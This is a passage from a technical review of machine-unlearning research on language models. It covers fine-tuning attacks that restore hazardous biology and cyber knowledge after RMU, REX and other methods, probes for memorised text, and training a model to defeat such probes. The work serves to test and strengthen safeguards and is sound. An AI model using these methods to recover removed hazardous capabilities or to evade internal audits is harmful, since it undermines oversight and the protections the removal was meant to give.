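For each set, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They stated the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so a method had to affect the facts and not just one way of stating them.

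They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

Fine-tuning brought accuracy back close to its original level on the first three sets, which the model had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger express this as

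$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the untaught facts. The rate was at least 88% for all three methods, which suggests that they hid most of the information and removed little of it.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's strength because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 80%, a model with no knowledge would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which restores 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

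To check that the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it the invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birth years stayed at 82%. The first half still held the birth years, and fine-tuning on part of the forget set quickly brought accuracy on the rest of it back to 83%.

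More aggressive unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the event years until accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep dropped to 25%. Although this badly damaged the model, fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten years.

For the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Several popular benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then measure how well a method removes them. Those benchmarks probably make unlearning look more durable than it would be on knowledge from pretraining,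 though Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

The test can also miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. It also works only for separate facts, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into pieces that don't help with one another.

### Related and unrelated text

Deeb and Roger tested an attacker who has hundreds of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested one who has only related text that omits the answers.

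In one experiment, Hu and colleagues took a model trained on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and unlearned 200 question-and-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned it on text that left out every pair mentioning one chosen book by each author. In one example, the original model named *Le Petit Sultan* as an author's second book, and the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law" instead. After fine-tuning on pairs that named only a different book, the model again answered *Le Petit Sultan*. The title can't be inferred from the other book, so it must still have been in the weights.

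In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Harry Potter material, trained it to forget that material, and then fine-tuned it again on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The model produced her name again. This result is less surprising, because the model's pretraining text almost certainly discussed the books too, and a few other characters' names may have been enough to make it recall them.

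In both experiments, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but it worked less well after more unlearning. In the TOFU experiment, the success rate also fell once fine-tuning went past about 40 steps, perhaps because the model was learning to repeat the titles in its fine-tuning text.

Hu and colleagues also tested this on hazardous knowledge. They unlearned the WMDP material from two models, then fine-tuned them on paragraphs of general background based on public articles and checked for direct answers. In one published example, an automated judge scored the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after fine-tuning on two public articles. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens. The experiment is also a less clean test than the one with the invented title, since good background text can help a model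 reason its way to an answer.

Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the domain can also restore knowledge. Before testing REX, Jin and colleagues applied nine post-hoc methods to three mixture-of-experts models, then fine-tuned them on 250 million tokens of general instruction data from which they had removed the life-science subsets. On the Qwen3.5 model, RMU had the best result of the nine methods, lowering accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, from 83.2% to 44.1%. Fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. On Gemma 4, gradient difference had lowered accuracy to 28.6%, close to guessing, and fine-tuning raised it to 77.4%. The fine-tuning data could have taught the models very little biology, so nearly all of this recovery must have come from knowledge they already had.

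Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored less accuracy in the cybersecurity tests. On WMDP-Cyber, the RMU version of Qwen3.5 rose from 27.5% to 40.6%, while the original model scored 55.3% after the same fine-tuning. On the biology test, fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of the Qwen3.5 version trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO). But NPO had lowered accuracy only from 83.2% to 76.4%, so there was little to restore.

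Hu and colleagues used small amounts of text close to the missing answer and looked for a particular word in the output. Jin and colleagues trained every weight on a very large general corpus and measured multiple-choice accuracy, which can rise even if a model can't produce the answer unprompted. We should therefore expect the result to depend on the amount of fine-tuning, how close the text is to the forgotten subject, and how the test measures recovery. If a short run on unrelated text fails to restore knowledge, that is weak evidence of removal, because related text or a longer run might succeed on the same model.

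### What the unlearning objectives ask for

A model can satisfy RMU's objective and still contain the facts, and experiments with the target vector show that the objective depends little on those facts.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random vector that RMU uses with vectors that represent a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. The method adds this vector to the hidden states of forget text and keeps those of other text unchanged. On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a truthfulness vector lowered it to 28.2%. The truthfulness vector also improved the model's answers on a test of common misconceptions. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a refusal vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 31.8%, but it also made the model refuse every harmless request in the test.

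The vector's direction therefore matters much less to the forgetting than to the side effects. Forgetting seems to depend more on how far the hidden states move. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every training step, the pushes largely cancelled out. The hidden states kept almost the same direction as in the original model (cosine similarity 0.98), and accuracy stayed at 53.1%. With a fixed vector, the similarity fell to 0.11 and accuracy to 26.5%. Later layers evidently can't use hidden states that have moved that far, even if the facts are still stored elsewhere in the weights. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their variants may only mask the knowledge.

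*BLADE* uses a different objective. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget text, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ \tau \ln V - H(p_t)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of forget tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the prediction at position $t$, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With $\tau$ set to 0.7 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target entropy is about 7.3, the same as spreading the probability evenly over some 1,400 tokens. Once a prediction is that uncertain, its loss and gradient are zero, which keeps the method from damaging the model by raising the entropy further than necessary. Between forgetting steps, the training repairs any damage to performance on the retain set, and a penalty grows whenever the retain loss exceeds its limit.

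BLADE scores well on the usual benchmarks, but the scores can reward suppression. On TOFU's smallest forget set, a model that never saw the invented authors gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, while the BLADE model gave them 0.002. BLADE's combined score was 0.808, compared with 0.655 for the model that never saw the authors. A method can therefore outscore a model that never learned the answers by making them less likely than that model does.

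BLADE also keeps the original weights frozen. It trains only small LoRA matrices that are added to those weights, with about 0.2% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage because a developer can switch the adapters off and get the old model back. If the developer published the adapters as a separate file, anyone else could do the same. Merging them into the weights would prevent this, but the forgetting would still depend entirely on the low-rank correction.

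The method held up well against rephrased questions and adversarial prompts, but fine-tuning on the original forget data weakened its effect. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think that training stops as soon as the forget text is hidden well enough, with no margin for an attack. The fine-tuning text contained the answers, so this test can't show how much was hidden. Even a model that had never learned about the authors would have learned some of the answers from that text.

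Other researchers have changed how the weights move and kept the existing objectives. Standard optimisers adjust each weight more or less separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each weight matrix as a whole. They decompose its gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction in the gradient, and update the matrix by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

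Dropping $\Sigma$ makes the update the same size in every direction, weak or dominant. Computing the decomposition at every training step would take too long, so the method uses faster approximations.

Choi and colleagues report that these updates reduce the recovery of forgotten knowledge when an attacker fine-tunes the model. One possible explanation is that equal steps in many directions disturb more of the places where a fact is stored. Improvements on the standard scores were uneven. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to forget 5% of TOFU, the best spectral version of NPO raised the overall score from 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.72 for a model trained without the data. When it had to forget 10%, NPO scored 0.69 with either kind of update. The models had learned all of these facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not extend to knowledge from pretraining.

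### How REX relocates knowledge

REX steers hazardous text towards the experts it adds by changing how the router scores them. The experts with the highest scores process each token. In the three models Jin and colleagues used, each layer has 128 or 256 experts and the router picks eight.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer, which start as copies of existing ones. Jin and colleagues choose which to copy by measuring how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and subtracting how often it picks it on general text. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general tokens, and another for 12% and 1%. REX would copy the second, because the router picks the first almost as often on general text. REX also multiplies the weights of the copied originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, which weakens their hazardous knowledge without disabling them.

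Training then uses both hazardous and general text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates only the original experts and the router, with the new experts turned off. This masking resembles SGTM's, but it can't remove knowledge already in the original experts. Jin and colleagues rely on the original experts gradually forgetting it during training on general text.

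Two additional losses separate the routes. The first controls the average share of routing weight that the new experts receive. On hazardous text, it penalises a share below a set floor, in proportion to the shortfall. On general text, it penalises a share above a set ceiling, in proportion to the excess. For Qwen3.5, the floor is 75% and the ceiling is 2%. A low average share can still leave a new expert among the eight that process a general token, so the second loss acts on the ranking:

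$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\right)\right]$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score that still gets an original expert picked, and $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any new expert. The loss is zero only when every new expert scores at least $\delta$ below $s_K$. Without this loss, the model might come to depend on experts that the developer plans to delete when it processes general text.

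After this training, the new experts' share of routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On cybersecurity text it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The cybersecurity corpus is much smaller, so Jin and colleagues trained on it for fewer tokens.

"Relocation" is a slightly misleading name for some of these runs. In four of the six combinations of model and domain, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the new experts had a learning rate of zero, so they remained copies of the original experts and the hazardous text trained only the router. Because the copies already contained the knowledge, Jin and colleagues only had to route text to them and let the originals lose that knowledge.

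### What deletion removes and what the RMU pass hides

The next table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for each step, before any later fine-tuning.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU pass | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same RMU pass on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

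Deleting the new experts lowered accuracy, whereas accuracy stayed at about 79% when Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2. But deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the original advantage over guessing in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and about a sixth in Gemma 4, and the rest stayed in the shared weights.

The routing losses account for a small part of the gain. On Intern-S2, the full method left 64.3% after deletion, compared with 70.2% without the routing losses and 68.4% with gradient masking alone. Each figure comes from a single run, and even the full method left much of the biology knowledge outside the new experts.

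Jin and colleagues therefore added the RMU pass, which lowered accuracy more than deletion did. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in those experts. But the experts hold less of it than this 48-point gap suggests, since removing them before the RMU pass lowered accuracy by only 19 points. More likely, the restored experts give hazardous text a route around the layers that RMU scrambled, so the later layers can again use knowledge that was already there.

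Deletion also removed some neighbouring knowledge. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% across MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% across all other subjects. RMU alone did much less of this damage. After RMU, the original Intern-S2 model still answered 85.8% of the biology and health questions correctly, but only 33.3% of those in WMDP-Bio. This large gap suggests that the model still knew the material WMDP-Bio tests.

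### Fine-tuning with the experts in place

Jin and colleagues' main result is that REX resists later fine-tuning. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best baseline, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX.

The two figures come from different procedures. The baselines were fine-tuned as they were. For REX, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the full model, and then deleted the experts again. A developer would do the same before release, when pretrained models are normally fine-tuned into assistants. REX allows this fine-tuning without bringing back much of the hazardous knowledge in the public version.

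Someone who downloads the model gets a version without the new experts, so any fine-tuning changes the weights that remain. Jin and colleagues tested this case in an ablation that applied the same fine-tuning directly to the model without the new experts. The table compares the result with the baseline that ended lowest in each case.

| Model and test | Lowest baseline | REX without the new experts | REX with the new experts, deleted afterwards |
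|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 76.0% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 75.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 60.8% | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 40.6% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 40.1% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 35.5% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

The middle column is a better estimate of how an open release would behave. There, REX still beats every baseline in five of the six cases, by 4 to 13 points, and roughly ties on Gemma 4's cybersecurity test. This advantage is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

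Fine-tuning without the new experts brought Qwen3.5's biology accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 62.9% after deletion without the RMU pass. For Intern-S2, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. In both models, ordinary fine-tuning on text without life sciences almost exactly cancelled the effect of the RMU pass, but the effect of deletion remained. We would expect this if deletion removed knowledge and the RMU pass suppressed what was left. The effect of the RMU pass lasted better on other tests. Accuracy ended 14 points lower than after deletion alone on Gemma 4's biology test, and 7 to 12 points lower on the cybersecurity tests.

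It is less clear why accuracy stays so much lower when the new experts are in place during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues say that the router sends hazardous text to those experts, so the updates from that text are deleted with them. This would explain the result if the fine-tuning data contained much hazardous text, but they had removed the life-science subsets, so it should have contained few biology tokens. Alternatively, the full model may already do well on scientific text, leaving little error to drive updates to the other weights that would undo the RMU pass. Measuring how much the RMU-edited layers change in each procedure would help test this.

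Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public version again, so no one knows how far the 42.8% would rise when users adapt it. If only the RMU pass keeps much of the biology hidden, the figure seems likely to rise towards 63%.

Even the 63% figure doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the model kept. There is no data-filtered version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to compare with, and a model that had learned only general biology would also answer some of these questions correctly.

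### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If an edited model behaves as its developer wants but still stores the unwanted knowledge, the developer can train a new model to copy the behaviour and discard the old one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with distillation, which trains a student network to match the next-token probabilities of the edited model, called the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs show. If unlearning has made the teacher's predictions on virology text useless, the student learns no useful virology from them, even if the teacher's weights still store it.

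Lee and colleagues first showed why new weights are necessary. They trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, an ideal target for unlearning. The outputs changed as intended, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the old ability. Matching a filtered model's behaviour is therefore not enough if training starts from weights that already contain the knowledge.

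Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network made the unlearning much more resistant to fine-tuning. It also takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO. They add random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distil the unlearned model into that damaged copy. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

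That comparison comes from language and arithmetic tasks, which are easier to separate from a model's other abilities than virology is. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The student can still learn anything the teacher's outputs reveal, so the method depends on the first unlearning step suppressing the whole domain, not just the answers to test questions.

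The strongest setting also takes a lot of compute if a developer wants both a full version and a restricted one, because UNDO adds 60–80% of a pretraining run to the one that produced the full model. GRAM produces both versions from one run, but only if the developer sets it up before pretraining starts. REX can start from a finished model, and it needed about 273 million tokens of relocation training for Qwen3.5's biology knowledge, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. However, ordinary fine-tuning could recover far more of that knowledge after REX.

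## What the network's internals show

Relearning tests depend on the text and training schedule the tester chooses, so a weak test can miss knowledge that remains in the network. Researchers can also look for that knowledge in the network's hidden states, its weights and the gradients that a piece of text produces. These measurements don't require relearning, but the signals they detect aren't always knowledge that anyone could use.

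### Decoders trained on half of an encoding

Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that encodes images of handwritten digits as 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other 16. One decoder rebuilt the images from all 32 numbers.

They also trained two "certificate" decoders. Each tried to rebuild all ten digits from only one half of the encoding, and its gradients could not change the encoder. The certificate given the 5-to-9 half rebuilt those digits with an average error of 0.08 to 0.09 per pixel. On 0 to 4, its error was 0.31 to 0.33, and it produced nearly the same picture every time. A decoder with no information about the image it should rebuild does best by always producing one typical image, so the 5-to-9 half probably held little information about 0 to 4.

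If a certificate succeeds, the information must be in its half of the encoding, because the decoder has no other source. A failure shows only that this decoder, a three-layer network trained in this way, couldn't extract the information. The failure here is stronger evidence of absence than most, since the same decoder could rebuild 5 to 9 from the same 16 numbers. But the certificate tests only the encoding. The encoder's earlier layers learned from all ten digits, so they could still detect the strokes of a 2 even if the last layer passed none of that information to the 5-to-9 half. Retraining the last layer might expose it, much as fine-tuning can expose knowledge in shared weights.

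The clean split also depended on heavily penalizing large values in the encoding. With that penalty, training a separate autoencoder on each set of digits gave a similar split without routing. Routing was more useful in a harder version, where images of 0 to 4 could update both halves. A stronger penalty on the 5-to-9 half still kept 0 to 4 out of it. Under many other settings, the certificate still did worse on 0 to 4 than on 5 to 9, but by a smaller margin.

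### Gradient sizes in SGTM

Shilov and colleagues used gradients to examine how SGTM copes with missing labels. They took a bilingual story model trained with every Spanish story labelled as forget data. They ran test stories through it without any masking, as if the stories had no label. For each story, they measured the relative gradient norm of the module and of the shared weights:

$$r = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

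The relative gradient of a group of weights is the size of its gradient divided by the size of the weights themselves. Spanish stories gave the module a larger relative gradient than the shared weights, while English stories did the opposite. The module also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. Shilov and colleagues take this as evidence of absorption.

The separation was much weaker in the shared weights, where gradients from Spanish stories were only slightly smaller than those from English ones. SGTM's Spanish loss hardly fell when up to 20% of the Spanish stories had no label, although the shared weights should have learned a good deal from the unlabelled stories if gradient size measured learning. Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient norms alone may not explain their results, and that gradient direction probably matters too.

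Direction matters because gradients from different stories can cancel. If one story pushes a weight up by 1 and the next pushes it down by 1, each gradient has a norm of 1 but the weight ends up unchanged. Dividing the gradient's norm by the norm of the weights can also mislead. If the module's weights have a norm of 10 and the shared weights a norm of 60, relative gradients of 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to absolute gradients of 0.5 and 0.6, so the shared weights receive the larger gradient.

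The measurement also leaves out how much the shared weights would learn from Spanish without the module, which is needed to test for absorption. An experiment could run the same Spanish stories with the module on and then off, and compare the shared weights' gradients. Much larger gradients with the module off would support absorption far more directly than a comparison between the module and the shared weights.

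### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's hidden state $h$ at one layer. In its usual form, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the text has the property. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and tests the probe on new ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, a probe might learn to separate true statements about viruses from false ones. If it also worked on viruses it had never seen, the hidden states would carry information about which statements are true.

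A probe's high score needs a baseline for comparison. Hidden states hold a lot of information about the words in the input, even in a network with random weights, so a probe may succeed by recognising vocabulary. A probe that fails may just be too simple or applied to the wrong part of the network.

### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, built a probe to detect whether a model has memorised a passage. For example, Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, can recite the MIT software licence from its opening words. They paired each memorised passage with a control they wrote in the same style, which the model had not memorised. They trained the probe on all the pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair.

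Memorised and control texts could also differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. Rupa and Andy therefore repeated the procedure with two sets of controls, neither of them memorised, and subtracted the result. At layer $d$, the memorisation gap is

$$g_d = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{memorised vs control}}(d) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{control vs control}}(d)$$

Averaged across layers, the gap was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same passages. More than half of the average gap therefore doesn't depend on anything the model learned. But the trained model's gap was largest in the middle layers, while the random model's peaked in the first layer and vanished by the last.

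The probe detects a sign that the model has memorised a passage, not the mechanism that recites it. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at the fourth layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still recited the memorised text, and the text's log-probability dropped by at most 0.12 per token.

### Probing after unlearning

Rupa and Andy first tested unlearning on a model with 810,496 parameters that had memorised one secret. Four of five published methods, including RMU and NPO, reduced the secret's probability from 1 to about one in 8,000 or less, while gradient ascent failed to suppress it. The probe still scored 100% after each of the five methods, but this is weak evidence because a probe can get that score by recognising a single string. Rupa and Andy acknowledge this problem in a related test with eight models that each held one secret.

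A second model, with nine secrets, allowed a better test because the probe could be evaluated on secrets left out of its training. The two removal methods were MEMIT, which edits the weights that store an association, and distillation from a "clean" teacher. The teacher had trained on the same prefixes with a new random continuation every time, so it had no fixed strings to memorise. The student started from the model that had memorised the secrets.

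| Model | Probability of reciting a secret | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 100% |
| After MEMIT | 0.00008 | 100% |
| After distillation | 0.00003 | 92% |
| Clean teacher | 0.000007 | 66% |

The student's outputs resembled the teacher's, but its hidden states still separated memorised prefixes from controls far better than the teacher's did. This is the most useful probing result because the teacher serves as a stand-in for a data-filtered model. It fits Lee and colleagues' finding that copying a filtered model's outputs into weights that already hold the knowledge leaves the old ability easy to restore. However, the probe only identifies prefixes that used to have a memorised ending, and can't recover the ending itself.

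Rupa and Andy also fine-tuned edited models on the secret itself, and it returned within one to three gradient steps. They conclude that the edits had not removed it. They tested their own edits to different parts of the network, not the five published methods. They also list the unedited model as needing two steps, although it could recite the secret from the start, so differences this small mean little. They don't report how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need to learn it from the same text. If it also needed only a few, the quick return would show how easy the secret is to learn.

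However, after 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text that left out the secret, the edited model gave the secret a probability below 0.003. By the logic of Deeb and Roger's test, this is mild evidence that little recoverable knowledge remained, even though the probe still scored 100%. But background text may be too weak an attack to expose a single arbitrary string.

The evidence from real memorised text in Pythia-70M is harder to interpret. Gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the memorised passages by 62 per token and nearly destroyed the model, yet the probe's accuracy in the last layer stayed at 92.9%. It was also 92.9% after NPO and after training the model to refuse, and 85.7% after RMU. These scores match 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, which suggests a very small test set. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best score from five layers, 92.9% was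 the 95th percentile of the results. The last layer alone has fewer chances to score well by luck than the best of five, but a difference of one answer is too small to rank the methods.

### When a probe points the wrong way

Rupa and Andy then trained a model to defeat the probe. Their method penalises the difference between memorised and control text along the direction the probe uses, and refits that direction during training. A new probe on Pythia-70M's last layer then misclassified every held-out passage. The hidden states still separated the two classes, because reversing every answer gives 100% accuracy. An auditor might mistake 0% accuracy for complete removal, which would instead leave accuracy near the chance level of 50%.

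They therefore report the larger of the accuracy and its complement, $\max(a, 1-a)$. This correction also raises the scores of probes that have learned nothing. In their simulation, such a probe averaged 66% with seven held-out passages, so a corrected score of 66% on that few passages is no better than chance.

The training had also targeted only the last token of each passage. An attacker who averaged the hidden states over all tokens and chose from eight kinds of classifier reached 97.9% accuracy. Extending the penalty to the averaged states reduced a linear probe's accuracy at the third layer to 55%, but the best nonlinear classifier there still scored 79%. As with the certificates, one decoder's failure doesn't show that the information is gone.

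Whether a probe detects memorised text also depends on how the model learned it. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorised a new string, then applied a probe trained on passages from pretraining. The probe scored 50% on the new string at nearly every layer. This supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion that models store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

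### How far the hidden states move

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much unlearning changes a model's hidden states and whether the change predicts recovery. They classify forgetting by what happens after a further round of fine-tuning. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on task $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. The two drops in performance are

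$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T)$$

Forgetting is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget task is close to zero, and irreversible if a large drop remains. It is catastrophic if unlearning causes a large drop on both the forget and retain tasks. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The relearning data can be the forget set, retain data or unrelated text, and is no larger than the forget set.

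Their main summary measure starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. For each layer, they take the two main directions of the original model and measure how far the average hidden state has moved along them. The mean PCA distance averages this movement over the $L$ layers:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\left(\Delta_{i,1}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta_{i,2}\right)^2}$$

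where $\Delta_{i,1}$ and $\Delta_{i,2}$ are the movements along the two directions in layer $i$. They also use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in two models and gives a score from 0 to 1. A third measure, Fisher information, averages the squared gradient of each weight to estimate how strongly the model's predictions depend on it.

After a single unlearning request on Yi-6B, centered kernel alignment (CKA) stayed close to 1 in every layer. Accuracy on the forget set fell, but relearning largely restored it, so the forgetting was reversible and non-catastrophic. The next table gives results for gradient ascent on the same model after 100 requests. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set, and relearning used all the forget data.

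| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models had collapsed on both the forget and retain sets. The PCA distance separated the two that could recover from the one that couldn't before any relearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that small changes near the output can ruin predictions but leave the earlier layers mostly intact, while large changes across many layers compound and can't be undone. RMU followed the same pattern. At the middle learning rate, accuracy fell to 22.1% and then recovered to 78.5%.

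No single distance threshold predicts recovery across models and methods. In another run, Yi-6B had a distance of 31.7 and recovered completely, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 33.9 and stayed at 0.2%. The same Llama model recovered to 73.2% from a distance of 1.8 after gradient ascent, but to only 43.6% from a distance of 1.3 after NPO. The measure seems most useful for comparing settings of one method on one model.

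"Reversible" also doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge survived. After relearning, some models scored higher on the forget set than the original had, up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues think that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen useful features. A simpler explanation is that the models learned more of the forget set by training on it during relearning.

Their tests with other data avoid this problem. In the Yi-6B run with a distance of 31.7, training on unrelated text alone raised forget accuracy from 0% to 65.7%. But the forget set in these tests consists of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and a model that had never seen those documents might also score well on them. Xu and colleagues compare each model with the original, not with one trained without the documents. Much of the recovery could therefore be a broken model regaining general ability.

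One method seemed to produce irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. It combined gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set, and WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. On Yi-6B, forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. Retain accuracy also fell by about 10 points, which isn't negligible. "Irreversible" here means only that a limited attack, using relearning data with no forget text, failed to restore performance. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore it.

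### Models with a deleted module

No published study seems to have probed the shared weights of a GRAM, SGTM or NULLs model after its module was deleted. SGTM's gradient norms are the closest evidence, but they were measured with the module still in place. The probing and PCA results all concern post-hoc methods, so they may not apply to shared weights that had little opportunity to learn the knowledge.

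The missing experiment would need fairly little compute, since it requires no further training of the language model. Someone could fit the same probes to every layer of an ablated SGTM model and its data-filtered counterpart. The probes should test for a property that depends on biology knowledge, such as whether a statement about a gene is true, because any competent model can tell biology from history by its vocabulary. If the probes did better on the SGTM model, something about biology had leaked into its shared weights. The early drop in SGTM's biology loss during fine-tuning makes this worth checking.

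### When internal and behavioural tests disagree

Internal measurements are most useful when two models can't be distinguished by their outputs. The three collapsed Yi-6B models all failed on the forget set, and only their hidden states gave any indication of which could recover. A probe can also find traces in a model whose outputs match a clean model's, as in the distillation test.

If a probe detects a trace but relearning is no faster than in a data-filtered model, the trace may not be useful to an attacker. The trace might mark a passage as familiar without storing its contents, or the relearning attack might have been too weak. A second attack with more text, or with text closer to the missing facts, can help tell these explanations apart. If the probe detects nothing and the model still relearns much faster than the filtered one, the relearning result should count for more, because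 the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer or token, or tested the wrong direction.

How much an unexplained trace matters depends on why the developer wanted the material removed. For hazardous biology, a sign that the model once saw a paper does little harm if nobody can recover the paper's contents. For personal data or copyrighted text, the same sign could reveal that a particular document was in the training set, and someone may have wanted to keep that fact private.

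## Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Someone who can only type prompts can't fine-tune a model or read its hidden states, but they can teach it something in the prompt. If they define a "dorfel" as a spoon full of holes and ask what a dorfel is bad for, a competent model will probably mention soup, although it has never seen the word. This is in-context learning, which *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes as adapting to a task through the input instead of through weight updates. Attention heads carry information from the definition to later positions, where it affects the predictions. The model can use the new word only while the definition stays in the prompt.

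After a module is deleted, a prompt can elicit knowledge that the shared weights still hold, or it can supply knowledge that they lack. Suppose a user asks which animal carries an obscure virus. If the prompt begins with five answered questions about unrelated viruses and the model names the right animal, the answer came from its weights or from a lucky guess. If the prompt contains a paragraph that names the animal, a right answer shows only that the model can use information in the prompt. Only elicited answers are evidence of leakage, and they have to be compared with those of a data-filtered model given the same prompt.

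### Eliciting what the weights still hold

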